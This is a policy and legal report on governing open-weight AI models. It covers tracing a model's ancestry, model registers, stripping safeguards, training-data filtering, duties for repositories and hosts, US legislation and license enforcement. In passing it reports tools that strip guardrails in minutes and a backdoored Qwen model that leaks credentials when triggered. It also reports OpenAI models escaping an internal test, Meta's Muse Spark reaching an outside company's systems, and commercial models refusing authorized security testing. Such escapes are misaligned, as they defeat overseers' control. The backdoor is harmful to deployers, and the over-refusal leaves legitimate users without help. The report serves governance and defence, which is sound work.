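Nikolić and colleagues ran the test on more than 600 Hugging Face models in two collections. When it had to pick a model's parent from a list of candidates, using 3,000 prompts, 90% to 95% of the parents it named were correct, and it found 80% to 90% of the true relationships. The task was easier when the researchers named a suspected parent in advance, as an investigator asking about M would, and almost every positive result was correct.

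The result depends heavily on the choice of controls. With only four randomly chosen controls, accuracy among the positive results fell to 55% in one collection and below 10% in the other. Company A and the accused firm would therefore have good reason to dispute the choice of controls. Sending more prompts finds more true descendants, but it also picks up models that resemble each other because they learned from similar data. The null hypothesis concerns similarity, so even when the p-value is very small, one can still dispute whether the similarity comes from descent. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) criticizes methods that pick the single most similar candidate or rely on thresholds found by experiment, and proposes a method with formal statistical guarantees.

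A more recent test checks whether two models make the same mistakes. *Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) selects 40 multiple-choice questions on which the original model reliably picks a particular wrong answer and an unrelated model seldom does. The suspected descendant answers each question four times, with the options in a different order each time. Its score is the share of the 160 replies that repeat the original's mistake.

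Zhang and colleagues compared 770 pairs of models drawn from a set of 56, with 98 of the pairs related. With the threshold set to flag at most 1% of unrelated pairs, Stemma identified 87.8% of the related ones and Nikolić and colleagues' test identified 19.4%. Much of that gap came from the way chatbots wrap a user's question in extra text. When Zhang and colleagues removed this formatting from every model, Nikolić and colleagues' test ranked the pairs slightly better overall, but Stemma still did best when false alarms had to be rare. Stemma also still worked when the models were given new standing instructions or allowed to consult documents.

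Neither group tested its method against someone who adapts a model to avoid detection. Heavy fine-tuning can also erase the similarities. The models tested had at most 4 billion parameters in the first study and 14 billion in the second, so the error rates may not hold for the largest models.

A 1% false alarm rate is fairly low when a regulator already suspects one service, but it can produce more false flags than correct ones when the regulator screens many. At Stemma's measured rates, a regulator screening 10,000 services, of which 50 run M or a derivative, would correctly flag about 44 and wrongly flag about 100. Zhang and colleagues warn against basing enforcement on their scores alone and recommend considering them together with licenses, development records and other technical evidence.

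A regulator could sensibly use a service's answers to decide whose weights to inspect, then compare those weights with the suspected parent model's. It would need legal power to demand the weights and would have to keep them confidential. An accused company could defend itself with its training records, which a company that trained its own model should have.

### What uploaders declare about ancestry

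Technical tests would matter less if people reliably declared which model they had started from. Researchers have drawn very large family trees of models from what uploaders declare on Hugging Face.

*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) examined 1.86 million models on Hugging Face. One family, descended from an IBM model, had 147 members across five generations. Some lineages ran to nearly 40 generations. Even a small error rate in naming parents would break many of these chains. If each uploader had a 90% chance of naming the parent correctly, only 59% of five-link chains would be intact.

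About 67% of the models had a model card, the page on which an uploader describes a model. Almost all models in family trees had one, but a derivative's card was on average about half as long as its parent's, and about 30% of derivatives' cards contained wording that suggests a program wrote them. The family trees include only relationships that uploaders declared, so they don't show how many derivatives went undeclared.

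*Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery* examined more than 800,000 models and found that about 60% had no card or one with no useful information about ancestry. Many of the remaining cards named only the model at the root of the tree. From a manual check of 500 cards, the researchers estimated that fewer than 165,000 models, about a fifth, had cards that named their actual parent. In *Auditing a Model-Hub Benchmark* (2026), a program that simply read the text of the cards found the right parent for 54.3% of 2,055 derivatives whose parent was already known.

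Software can fill in some missing details. In *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting*, Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues (2026) studied 317,133 language models and found that uploaders had left more than half of the entries for license and method of derivation empty. The researchers predicted the missing entries from each model's tags and its configuration file, which describes the architecture. This raised the number of derivation chains with a method listed at each step from 31,795 to 131,788. Because the added entries are predictions, a regulator would need better evidence before imposing a penalty.

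These gaps arose when declaring a parent placed almost no burden on uploaders. If a declaration brought a duty to test the model and report incidents, some uploaders would stop making it. The law could penalize false or missing declarations, but catching them would require the technical tests. *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (2025) proposes using weights to fill in the unknown parts of the tree. This would rely less on uploaders' honesty but would work only for models whose weights are available.

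### Why distillation is hardest to prove

Comparing weights cannot detect distillation. The new model can start from its own random weights, so Zhu and colleagues define it as independent of its teacher, and their test is correct when it finds no connection.

Tests based on answers don't settle the matter either. Zhang and colleagues included several distilled models in their experiment, but checked only whether Stemma could identify the model whose weights each one started from. One was a Mistral model that its uploader had trained on answers from a DeepSeek model. They classed it as a relative of Mistral, so Stemma's success rate doesn't measure how well it would identify the model that supplied the answers.

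A model can also pick up another's habits without deliberate distillation, because the public web now contains a lot of AI-written text. DeepSeek gave this explanation in 2025, after OpenAI had accused it of distillation. In material published with its *Nature* paper on the R1 model, DeepSeek denied that R1 had learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, but acknowledged that the web pages used to train the underlying model included many answers from them. An investigator would expect R1's answers to resemble those of OpenAI's models under either company's account.

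The Chinese company Moonshot released its open-weight model Kimi K3 in July 2026. That month, Michael Kratsios, the White House's director of science and technology policy, accused Moonshot of improperly extracting data from US models through distillation and of illegally acquiring advanced Nvidia chips, according to The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*. The article does not describe the evidence for either claim, name the models that Moonshot allegedly used, or include a response from the company.

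Proving the accusation would not by itself show that Kimi K3 is a derivative of any particular model. Suppose Company A finds in its logs that accounts linked to a rival sent M ten million questions. That would be good evidence that the rival collected M's answers, and perhaps that it broke A's terms of service. Company A would still have to show that the rival trained on those answers, and that they contributed enough to meet the law's definition of distillation. Both could be checked against the rival's training data, but if the rival is in another country, an American regulator may have no way to obtain that data.

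A developer can prepare for such disputes by watermarking its model, which means building a recognizable pattern into it. Some researchers have designed watermarks meant to carry over to a model trained on the marked model's answers. But a watermark protects only models marked in advance, and *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* notes that embedding one can require costly retraining and may reduce a model's performance.

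For these reasons, a duty that extends to distilled models would be much harder to enforce than one limited to models that reuse M's weights. Regulators could avoid the problem by testing a powerful distilled model for dangerous abilities and regulating it based on the results, without having to prove which model it was distilled from.

### Registers

A register of models gives an investigator a record of who is responsible, which testing can't provide. In *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (2026), Hadfield describes a proposal that she, Tino Cuéllar and Tim O'Reilly first made in 2023. Developers would have to register their most advanced models with the national government before deploying them in the country. They would disclose the computing power and data used in training, the number of parameters, the tests they had run, and what they knew about each model's abilities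 and risks. The government would keep this information confidential. Models would not have to pass any test to be registered, but developers would face penalties for fraud or incomplete answers.

Commercial buyers would also have to check that a model was registered, much as employers in the United States must check that a new employee may legally work there, and could face penalties if they did not. Hadfield argues that this would spread the work of monitoring across the market and put pressure on foreign developers. It would also let the government halt a dangerous model quickly by suspending its registration. For that to work, buyers would need a technical way to keep checking a model's status, possibly every time they sent it a request.

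The proposed disclosures do not include a hash, a fingerprint or the name of a parent model. Adding these would make the register much more useful for tracing descent. If Company A deposited M's hash and a set of Stemma questions, for example, an official could check a suspicious service without asking A for help. The register could also record who currently holds M, so that investigators would know whom to contact about a newly discovered danger.

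China already has a filing system, though its main purpose is largely to control the content that AI services provide to the public. Companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public must complete a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China if their service could influence public opinion. An application built on a model that another company has filed can go through a simpler local registration. In public notices, the administration tells the companies behind these applications to display the model's name and filing number prominently or on the product's information page. Users and officials can then trace an application to a model and a responsible company without running any tests.

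Displaying a filed model's number doesn't prove that an application is running that model as filed. The application could be running a different one, or the model's owner could have changed the weights after filing. Hadfield notes that outsiders who test a closed model through an interface may struggle to tell whether the provider has modified it, or which model received their question. Comparing the application's answers with those of the filed model could expose a crude substitution but might miss a small change.

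Registers also work only if someone has a reason to file or to check. China's rules do not cover a company that develops or uses generative AI internally without offering it to the public. Hadfield leaves open whether a business should have to check the registration of an open-weight model it downloads for its own use. A 40-person firm that buys M and runs it privately may have no customers to check its registration and no public interface for an investigator to query. But Company A knows about the sale, so the law could require A to report the buyer's name to the register before handing over the weights.

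## What can still be required after weights are published

A company that sells a model to one firm can give a regulator the buyer's name. If it publishes the weights instead, anyone can download and copy them, and soon nobody knows who has the model. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on advanced open-weight models, warns that nobody can recall such a model after release and that current governance frameworks are not equipped for the resulting risks.

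Publishing a model's weights weakens both kinds of law. An organization-based law still binds Company A, but Company A no longer controls what happens to M. A model-based law would bind more people than any regulator could supervise.

### Which duties survive publication

Company A can complete some duties, such as testing M, before it publishes the weights. Other duties require only information, such as warning the public about a danger discovered years later. But after publication, the company can't perform any duty that depends on controlling the weights.

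| Duty | Can Company A still perform it after publishing M? | Who else could help? |
|---|---|---|
| Test for dangerous abilities | Yes, and it can do so before release | Governments and researchers, who can download M |
| Keep dangerous material out of the training data | Only if it did so before training | Nobody |
| Report incidents | Yes, but it will hear about few of them | Hosts and deployers |
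| Correct a flaw | It can release a better version but can't make anyone use it | Hosts and deployers, by replacing their copies |
| Monitor use and block dangerous requests | Only on its own service | Hosts and deployers |
| Restrict access or withdraw M | No | Repositories and hosts, by removing their copies |
| Secure the weights against theft | No | Nobody |

Under the EU's Code of Practice, a provider must protect a model's weights only until it publishes or securely deletes them. The code also exempts from this duty any model that is less capable than one whose weights are already public. A company that publishes a model's weights could therefore end the duty to protect weaker closed-weight models, including those of its competitors.

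Most of the EU's other rules would still apply to M. The AI Act exempts free and open-source models from some documentation duties unless they pose systemic risk, so Company A would still have to evaluate M and report serious incidents. *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) nevertheless finds significant gaps in how the act and the code handle open-weight models.

Testing before release matters more for an open-weight model because the developer can't add a filter or withdraw the model if it discovers a danger later, as it could with a closed model. Its safety assessment has to remain correct for years, while other people find better ways to draw out the model's abilities. A regulator could ask the developer to offer the model through an API for several months first, and to publish the weights only if nothing alarming happens. This would reveal some attempts at misuse,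 though criminals might wait for the weights.

### How easily safeguards come off

Removing the safeguards from an open-weight model took about 45 minutes in 2024 and had become easier by 2026. *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (The Irish Times, 2026) describes tests in May 2026 by the Financial Times and Alice, an AI safety group, in which modified open-weight models responded to prompts about biological weapons, malware and child exploitation. The Financial Times also used a free tool to remove the safeguards from Meta's Llama 3.3 in less than 10 minutes, without specialist hardware.

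The tool's creator told the newspaper that people had used it to make more than 3,500 modified models, with 13 million downloads in total. He said he had stripped Google's Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release. The newspaper's report includes no independent confirmation of these figures, and the download count may include repeat downloads by the same person or program.

The Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test* reports that a separate pilot test by Tech Against Terrorism found almost no guardrails on modified open-weight models.

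A model that answers every question may still give a criminal little help. MLex's *UK testing finds text-based AI models offer little help for fraud, cybercrime* (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute ran about 20,000 evaluations of 14 models on long tasks that resembled real crimes. The institute found that text-based models gave little practical help with fraud, though "uncensored" open-weight models posed a higher risk than closed models with guardrails. Removing a model's refusals gives it no new knowledge, so the danger depends on what the model could already do.

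If Company A's test of a stripped version shows that M is safe enough only because it refuses dangerous requests, A shouldn't publish M. Some companies already claim to consider this kind of risk. A person close to Meta told the Financial Times that the company does not release models it judges to pose a "catastrophic" risk unless it finds sufficient ways to reduce the risk.

Removable safeguards are still worth having. In *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, MacCarthy (2026) points out that ordinary use of open-weight models also carries foreseeable risks. A company that uses M to manage its computer systems has no reason to remove M's safeguards, and it would benefit if A had made M less likely to damage other people's systems by accident.

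### Safeguards that persist in the weights

Regulators would have less need to supervise people who download models if a safeguard survived whatever those people did to the weights. Many earlier methods tried to suppress dangerous knowledge after a model had learned it, but other researchers could usually undo the suppression with at most a few hundred steps of fine-tuning (each step is one round of adjustments to the weights).

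In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to prevent models from learning dangerous biological knowledge at all. A program searched the training data for documents containing at least two terms from a list associated with that knowledge. The strictest version of the filter discarded every document it flagged, about 8% of the main training set. In another version, a small language model reviewed the flagged documents from the final stage of training and kept those it classified as harmless. Filtering used less than 1% as much compute as training.

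The researchers trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch and compared those trained on filtered data with one trained on the unfiltered data. They tested the models with multiple-choice questions about biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. Because always choosing the longest answer scored 46% on the original test, they removed questions that other models could guess from the answer choices alone. On a harder version, in which a model cannot compare the choices, the filtered models did no better than chance. In other subjects, they performed about as well as the unfiltered model.

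O'Brien and colleagues then attacked the filtered models by fine-tuning them on 305 million tokens of the kind of biology text the filter had removed. The models still resisted the attack after 10,000 steps, more than ten times as long as earlier defenses had lasted. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia text quickly undid circuit breaking, one of those earlier defenses, but did not restore the filtered models' missing knowledge.

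However, 305 million tokens is less than a thousandth of the 550 billion used to train each model. The attack took about 17 hours on two data-center chips, so a well-funded group could attempt a much larger one. The filtered models could also use dangerous information if someone put it in the prompt, as a search tool might. Adding circuit breaking helped prevent this, but none of the defenses held when an attacker both fine-tuned the model and supplied the information. O'Brien and colleagues note that a model may add little in such cases, because a person could run the same search without it.

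The experiment also used small models and tested factual knowledge, which is only part of what someone would need to make a weapon. Filtering is probably less suitable for preventing cyberattacks. A developer can remove papers on dangerous viruses, but skill at finding software flaws comes from ordinary programming ability, which the developer wants to keep.

OpenAI removed dangerous material from the data it used to train its open-weight GPT-OSS models, according to The Irish Times. Kawin Ethayarajh of the University of Chicago told the Financial Times that models trained this way could become naive and fail to recognize malicious requests. In a July 2026 post on Anthropic's website, the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, cited recent work by Anthropic and AE Studio on modular training strategies as another possibility. He called such methods promising but gave no results.

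A legislature could require Company A to show that M's dangerous abilities remain low after a stated amount of hostile fine-tuning, both with and without search tools. The requirement would have to apply before A trained M, because adding this protection later could mean retraining M. After publication, every copy would keep the protection without any action by the people who downloaded it.

### Model repositories

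Some companies still handle M between its publication and its use. Repositories such as Hugging Face are the easiest to regulate, because they are few and they store the weights. A repository can recognize an exact copy by its hash and can check a modified copy with the weight-comparison tests described earlier. Checking each upload against a short list of named models would be much easier than working out how every model on the site was derived.

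The law could require repositories to verify an uploader's claim about which model theirs was derived from, warn people who have downloaded a model that turns out to be dangerous, and remove models that a regulator has named. A repository could ask people who want a version with its safeguards removed to identify themselves and explain their purpose, so that safety researchers would still have access.

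These duties would probably affect most casual users. If the figure of 13 million downloads of modified models is accurate, each model has been downloaded an average of roughly 3,700 times, which suggests that most people download a version someone else has already stripped. Without those versions, they would have to strip a model themselves. That might take only 10 minutes, but many would not bother or know how.

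A repository cannot remove copies that people already have or stop them from exchanging files directly. An American rule also would not bind a foreign repository with no business in the United States. MacCarthy accepts this limit but thinks a ban would still push dangerous models into the same underground markets as stolen credit cards, making the models unattractive to ordinary companies. A ban on tools for removing safeguards would be harder to justify than a ban on particular models. GitHub told the Financial Times that it allows source code that could help someone develop malware because such code has educational value and, on balance, benefits security researchers.

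### Cloud hosts

Many people use open-weight models without downloading them, by sending requests to a company that hosts them. The host controls the servers and can see the requests, so for its own customers it can do most of what Company A could do with a closed-weight M, such as filter dangerous requests, cut off abusers, keep records, report incidents and replace a faulty version. But as noted earlier, no existing rule with a compute threshold imposes an obligation for running a finished model.

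When a customer installs the model on a rented bare server, the host may have no lawful or technical way to inspect what the server is running. The host could verify the customer's identity and respond to a court order, but a duty to filter requests would be unworkable.

The best available figures on hosted use come from OpenRouter, an American service that passes requests to many models. In August 2026, 60% of the tokens that its American users requested came from open-weight models, most of them Chinese, according to a congressional report described in *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026). These figures don't show what share of all AI use, or of open-weight use, duties on hosts would reach, because OpenRouter's customers are people who shop around among models and its records leave out models that companies run on their own machines. The congressional report warns that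 such data could "drastically understate" how widely companies use Chinese open-weight models.

Police also have an interest in what hosts record. *Responding to the Risks of Open-Weight AI Models* (2026), from the British defense and security think tank RUSI, notes that most documented criminal use of AI has so far involved closed-weight models. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI reported disrupting a scam network in Cambodia that used ChatGPT. If the network had run an open-weight model on its own computers, no developer or host could have noticed and shut down its account. RUSI wants the UK to clarify how its investigatory powers apply to open-weight models before criminals routinely use them. Requiring hosts to keep records would give investigators records to request, but it would also create a store of sensitive conversations, so the law would have to limit who could see them and for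 how long.

### Commercial deployers

Many companies build M into products, but a regulator can identify many of them, and they have customers and reputations to lose. In October 2026, Microsoft and NVIDIA published guidance for such companies. According to Help Net Security, the two firms warn that the original developer can no longer enforce its safeguards everywhere. They recommend surrounding the model with controls that a company can update quickly, including input and output filters, access limits and human oversight. They also advise companies to watch for new variants of a model and newly reported weaknesses, and to record any unsigned model as an open risk.

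One experiment shows why a deployer should care where its copy of a model came from. ProjectDiscovery, a security company, used a public dataset and a rented chip to hide a backdoor in an open-weight Qwen model. When the model ran inside a coding tool and the trigger appeared, it leaked a project's credentials. The researchers thought almost no security product in use would detect this.

Some deployers already take similar precautions. According to the congressional report, DoorDash says it checks model files with cryptographic hashes, accepts only secure file formats and treats all model output as untrusted. A law could require such practices without making a small company repeat Company A's tests for biological weapons.

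Duties on commercial deployers would reduce accidents and protect their customers, but would do little about deliberate misuse. Amodei similarly argues that banning American businesses from using open-weight models would do little to prevent attacks, since people planning them are unlikely to be legitimate businesses. Hosts and repositories have a better chance of obstructing those people. Nobody supervises a person who runs a model stripped of its safeguards at home, and ordinary criminal law is the main constraint on them.

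### The industry letter and the case for openness

Washington began to consider restrictions on open-weight models in July 2026, after Moonshot released Kimi K3. Microsoft's open letter of July 24, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), had more than 270 signatories by August 3, including NVIDIA, Meta, Google and OpenAI. The letter concedes that developers cannot control weights once they are released and that people can seldom trace or reverse modified versions, but it opposes banning open weights in response.

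The economic argument is that start-ups, hospitals and universities can adapt an open-weight model without paying to train one from scratch, and can keep their data on their own machines. According to the congressional report that Uren describes, American models cost up to 30 times as much per token as Chinese open-weight ones when companies paid for access through an API. A customer with its own copy is also protected if the supplier raises prices, changes the model or withdraws it.

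Open weights can also help defenders. Mishcon de Reya's *Examining Anthropic’s proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026) discusses the July attack on Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's closed-weight models escaped from an internal test. OpenAI had reduced the models' refusals for the test, while the defenders' commercial models restricted the abilities they needed. The law firm adds that commercial models often refuse to help with authorized security testing, and that such work can currently be done reliably only by running an open-weight model locally. Restrictions that bind only law-abiding customers may therefore leave them worse equipped than their attackers.

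Outside researchers need the weights too. O'Brien and colleagues released their models so that others could study how filtering works. Methods for tracing a model's descent also work best when investigators can see its weights. If only a few companies could examine advanced models, everyone else would have to rely on those companies to find and disclose flaws.

Supporters also argue that regulators should compare open-weight models with what criminals could already use. Kommersant's *Победа открытых весов*, a Russian article, attributes this argument to Princeton researchers, who think the added risk is usually small. The Benton Institute's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* explains that in 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a federal agency, recommended monitoring powerful open-weight models without immediately restricting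 them.

These are good reasons to reject a general ban, but most of them are compatible with mandatory testing. A hospital loses little if Company A has to test M for a month before publishing it. The argument about added risk is also persuasive only for some models, such as one that resembles many others. It would not apply to the first published model that could guide a novice through making a pathogen, and testing would help identify such a model.

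### Anthropic's contrary position

Anthropic was the only frontier laboratory that declined to sign the letter, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). In his July post, Amodei wrote that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and he called those without dangerous capabilities a public good. He wants safety testing to be mandatory before release for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

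Amodei disagrees with the letter's claims that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He worries most about biology, where a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while a defense could take years to develop and distribute. The comparison with software security is weaker here because programmers can often fix a flaw within days and send the fix to every user.

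Anthropic has a commercial interest in this dispute, since it sells access to closed-weight models that compete with free ones. Mishcon de Reya observes that a wealthy laboratory can afford testing more easily than a small open-source team. The law firm still thinks a capability threshold with exemptions for smaller developers is the right structure, as long as AI laboratories don't set the threshold alone.

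### The August 2026 exemption

On August 4, 2026, the White House told leading AI companies that its new voluntary testing program would not cover open-weight models. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) attributes this account to three unnamed people familiar with the policy. The program follows a June 2 executive order that directs agencies to let developers give the government access to advanced models for up to 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reports that the framework was still unpublished in September, so outsiders couldn't check its exact wording.

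If the reports are accurate, the exemption covers the kind of model for which testing before release is more valuable. Company A can repair a closed-weight model after release, but it can't repair the copies of M once the weights are published. MacCarthy gives the example of Meta, whose closed-weight Muse Spark 1.1 reached an external company's systems during a cybersecurity test. Meta plans to publish the weights of the next version, 1.2, and MacCarthy sees no reason why that should excuse 1.2 from the same review.

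One practical argument for the exemption is that a Chinese developer might refuse to submit its model, leaving American open-weight developers to bear the delay alone. Five Democratic senators raised a related concern the same day, in a letter quoted in The Business Times' *Trump advisers tell AI firms open-weight models will not be put through safety tests*. They warned that opaque restrictions on American systems would make Chinese alternatives look cheaper and more predictable, but they also wanted Congress to make testing of the most advanced American models permanent. According to The Straits Times, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross said at a conference that a regulatory regime would become obsolete within 48 hours.

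The US government can still test any open-weight model, including a Chinese one, by downloading it on the day of release without anyone's permission. Testing then would be too late to prevent publication, but officials could warn hosts and deployers and ask repositories to remove the model. To influence a foreign company's model before publication, the United States would need the company's cooperation or leverage over it. Amodei thinks limited cooperation with China on biological weapons is possible, and MacCarthy would make access to the American market conditional on following US safety protocols.

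### Proposals in Congress by December 2026

Some signatories of the industry letter also support mandatory testing. In September, OpenAI asked Congress for national rules based on capability, including required evaluations before deployment, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*.

The China FIREWALL Act, introduced in the autumn, would bar Chinese open-weight models from government devices and stop agencies from buying software that relies on them. This duty falls on deployers and depends on where a model comes from, not how dangerous it is. The American AI Security Act, introduced on November 10, would instead require developers to give the National Security Agency access to certain models before releasing them. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* explains that the review would last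 30 days, extendable by another 30, and that deployment would generally depend on following the agency's recommendations. If the government missed its deadline, the developer could go ahead.

The American AI Security Act would also require a review before a developer deploys a substantially modified model. This requirement would work for Company A's own updates to M. If it also applied to everyone who downloaded and changed M, the agency could face thousands of submissions, most of them for harmless models. People who had deliberately removed the safeguards would probably submit nothing.

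Both bills had gone to committee by mid-November. Democrats won control of both houses of Congress that month, but Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) wrote in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that it was unclear what form the Democrats' work on AI would take. On December 2, the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, urged lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight models (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*).

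## License conditions meant to bind every later user

Few people who download an open-weight model have a statutory duty to keep it safe. The developer's license is often the only document meant to restrict what they do with it. In a license, the owner of a right permits something they could otherwise forbid, and they can attach conditions to that permission.

Copyright allows those conditions to bind later users. Running, changing or sharing a file involves copying it, and a copyright owner can forbid copying. If Company A has a copyright in Model M, everyone who wants a copy needs A's permission, including people who get M from someone else. A can require them, as a condition of that permission, to accept limits on how they use M and to impose the same limits on anyone they pass it to. The technique comes from "copyleft" software licenses, which since the 1980s have required people who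 share modified versions of a program to do so on the same terms.

### What three licenses require

A behavioral-use license bans particular uses of a model. The best-known family is the Responsible AI Licenses, or RAIL. The OpenRAIL versions let anyone use, change and share a model for free, subject to a list of banned uses. *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use* (2025) found RAIL licenses on 12.1% of the models on Hugging Face and ordinary open-source licenses on 61.5%.

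The table compares an OpenRAIL license written for the image generator Stable Diffusion with licenses from Meta and the Chinese developer Moonshot.

| | CreativeML Open RAIL-M (2022) | Llama 3.1 Community License (2024) | Kimi K2.5 modified MIT license (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banned uses | An attached list, including medical advice and false information meant to harm others | A separate policy, which covers weapons development and running critical infrastructure, among other things | None |
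| What people who share the model must pass on | The use restrictions and a copy of the license | A copy of the agreement and a "Built with Llama" notice | The copyright and license notice |
| Models trained on its outputs | Count as derivatives if the aim is similar performance | Must have names starting with "Llama" if distributed | Not mentioned |
| Extra terms for large companies | None | Those with over 700 million monthly users at the model's release must ask Meta for a license | Products with over 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue must display "Kimi K2.5" |

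The OpenRAIL license goes furthest in trying to bind later users. Anyone who shares the model must include the use restrictions "as an enforceable provision" in their own agreement with the recipient. The license's definition of a derivative covers distilled models, unlike SB 1047's. The licensor also reserves a right to restrict the model remotely, but has no practical way to do this to a file on someone else's computer.

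Meta has changed its conditions from one version of Llama to the next. Llama 2's license banned using the model or its outputs to improve most other language models, while Llama 3.1's allowed this and added the naming rule. The terms for Llama 3.2 ban intentionally removing safety measures. Licenses in the RAIL family vary too. *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use* found that organizations writing their own versions had added clauses, dropped others and reworded the rest. Someone who merges models may therefore have to obey several different lists of banned uses.

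Moonshot's license for Kimi K2.5 has no safety conditions. Its display clause applies to derivatives as well as the original, but its purpose is to give Moonshot credit.

None of the three licenses requires anyone to test the model or guard the weights. They consist mainly of prohibitions and notices, so a duty to do expensive safety work would need another legal basis.

### A claim against the third holder of Model M

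Suppose Company A publishes model M under a license that forbids removing its safeguards and requires anyone who shares M to pass on the ban. A researcher accepts the license on a download page, fine-tunes M and uploads the new version to another site under the MIT license, which has no such ban. A start-up that has never seen A's terms downloads the researcher's version, removes the safeguards and sells access to the resulting model. Suppose also that a comparison of the weights has proved that the start-up's model derives from M, so the only dispute is about the law.

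The case would be fairly easy if M were ordinary software. In *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008), a company copied files from a free program for controlling model trains into its commercial product. The program's license allowed copying provided that people kept its authors' names and certain other notices, but the company left them out. A lower court thought the company had at most broken a promise. The federal appeals court held instead that the requirements were conditions of the permission to copy, so copying without meeting them could infringe the copyright.

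This reasoning would also apply to the start-up. The researcher had no right to share M without A's conditions, so the MIT label gave the start-up no valid permission. Copyright binds everyone, including people who never agreed to any terms, and not knowing A's conditions would not excuse the start-up's infringement.

Even with a clear copyright, some license conditions are harder to enforce than others. In *MDY Industries v. Blizzard Entertainment* (2010), another appeals court held that breaking a license term is copyright infringement only if the breach is connected to one of the copyright owner's exclusive rights, such as copying or adapting the work. Stripping safeguards changes the weights, so violating a ban on it might count as infringement. A ban on using M to write fraudulent emails has less to do with copying, and a court might treat it as only a contractual promise.

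#### Whether anyone owns a copyright in weights

*The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (Henderson and Lemley, 2024) argues that model weights are probably not protected by copyright in the United States. Copyright requires a human author, and although developers choose the training data and methods, an automated process sets the billions of weights. The US Copyright Office has compared prompting an AI system to giving instructions to a commissioned artist, which does not make someone the author of the picture. Henderson and Lemley think the same reasoning could apply to training.

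Henderson and Lemley's second argument is that copyright does not protect a procedure or method of operation, and that weights are instructions for turning inputs into outputs. Courts do protect object code, the ones and zeros that a computer runs, even though people can't read it. Henderson and Lemley respond that weights are different because object code is a translation of something a programmer wrote, whereas nobody wrote the weights.

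Company A could instead claim copyright in its selection of training data, arguing that the selection was creative. But developers mostly collect that data automatically, and the weights may not resemble the collection closely enough to count as a copy of it. A could also deliberately make M memorize a text that A owns and claim that every copy of M contains the text. Henderson and Lemley think developers would avoid this argument because authors are suing them on the similar theory that models contain copies of their books. Copyright probably does protect the software that runs M, but the start-up can replace it with another program.

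McCabe (2026), in *Shadow Derivatives*, agrees that weights are functional and fall outside copyright, and treats this exclusion as lawmakers' deliberate choice to leave useful knowledge free. No court has settled the question, as *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) notes, but that paper considers copyright in weights unlikely.

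Company A could still argue that it holds a copyright in the model. American copyright law requires only a little creativity, and a developer that wrote much of its own training material and carefully shaped the model's behavior would have a better claim than one that trained on a general copy of the web. Meta relied on copyright in March 2023, when it sent takedown requests to sites hosting unofficial copies of Llama. It gave up as the copies spread and recipients began to contest the requests. The episode did not settle the question, because a takedown request does not require a court to decide whether the copyright exists.

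#### Whether the start-up is bound by contract

Without copyright, A must rely on contract law, which normally binds only those who agreed. Lawyers call the relationship between the parties to a contract "privity". The researcher clicked to accept the license and so probably made a contract with A. American courts often require only reasonable notice of a website's terms to treat a user as having agreed to them. But the start-up downloaded M from a page that didn't mention A's terms. Henderson and Lemley note that people regularly re-upload models with the license changed or missing.

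If the researcher had obeyed the license, the start-up would have accepted the ban in its agreement with the researcher, and A might have been able to enforce that agreement as an intended beneficiary. But if one person passes the model on without the restrictions, everyone who gets it afterward can be free of them, unless A can show that they knew about the restrictions and helped someone break them.

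A may even have trouble holding the researcher to the license. State law governs contracts, and federal copyright law overrides, or "preempts", state law that creates rights equivalent to copyright. Courts disagree about when this applies to contracts. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), one appeals court enforced the license on a database of telephone listings, reasoning that a contract affects only its parties and so differs from a copyright. In 2022, another appeals court rejected a claim by Genius, a website that publishes song lyrics, that Google had breached the site's terms by copying its transcriptions. Genius did not own the lyrics, and the court concluded that it was trying to enforce a right equivalent to copyright.

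A federal judge in California went further in *X Corp. v. Bright Data* (2024). He held that a social media company could not use mass standard terms to build a private copyright system over posts it did not own. He acknowledged that state privacy laws serve a different purpose and should survive. Henderson and Lemley think clauses against harmful uses could survive for a similar reason, and that they have a better chance than clauses that stop people from training competing models. A's ban on removing safeguards protects the public, but it also restricts modification, which is close to what copyright covers.

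McCabe wants courts to hesitate before enforcing contracts that give a company exclusive control over what AI systems have learned. The main examples are service agreements between companies and AI vendors. Courts following that approach would probably be more willing to enforce a safety ban than a term that keeps customers from competing, provided the company imposing the ban does not use safety as an excuse to protect its market.

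#### What Company A has lost

Damages for breach of contract compensate the claimant for its own loss. A gave M away, so it did not lose a sale. It could claim that the start-up's service harmed its reputation, but that harm would be difficult to price. A could set a fixed sum for damages in the license, but a court would enforce it only if it was a reasonable estimate of the likely loss.

A court order might be more useful than money, but if only the researcher is bound, the court can order only the researcher to take down the upload, and the start-up keeps its copy.

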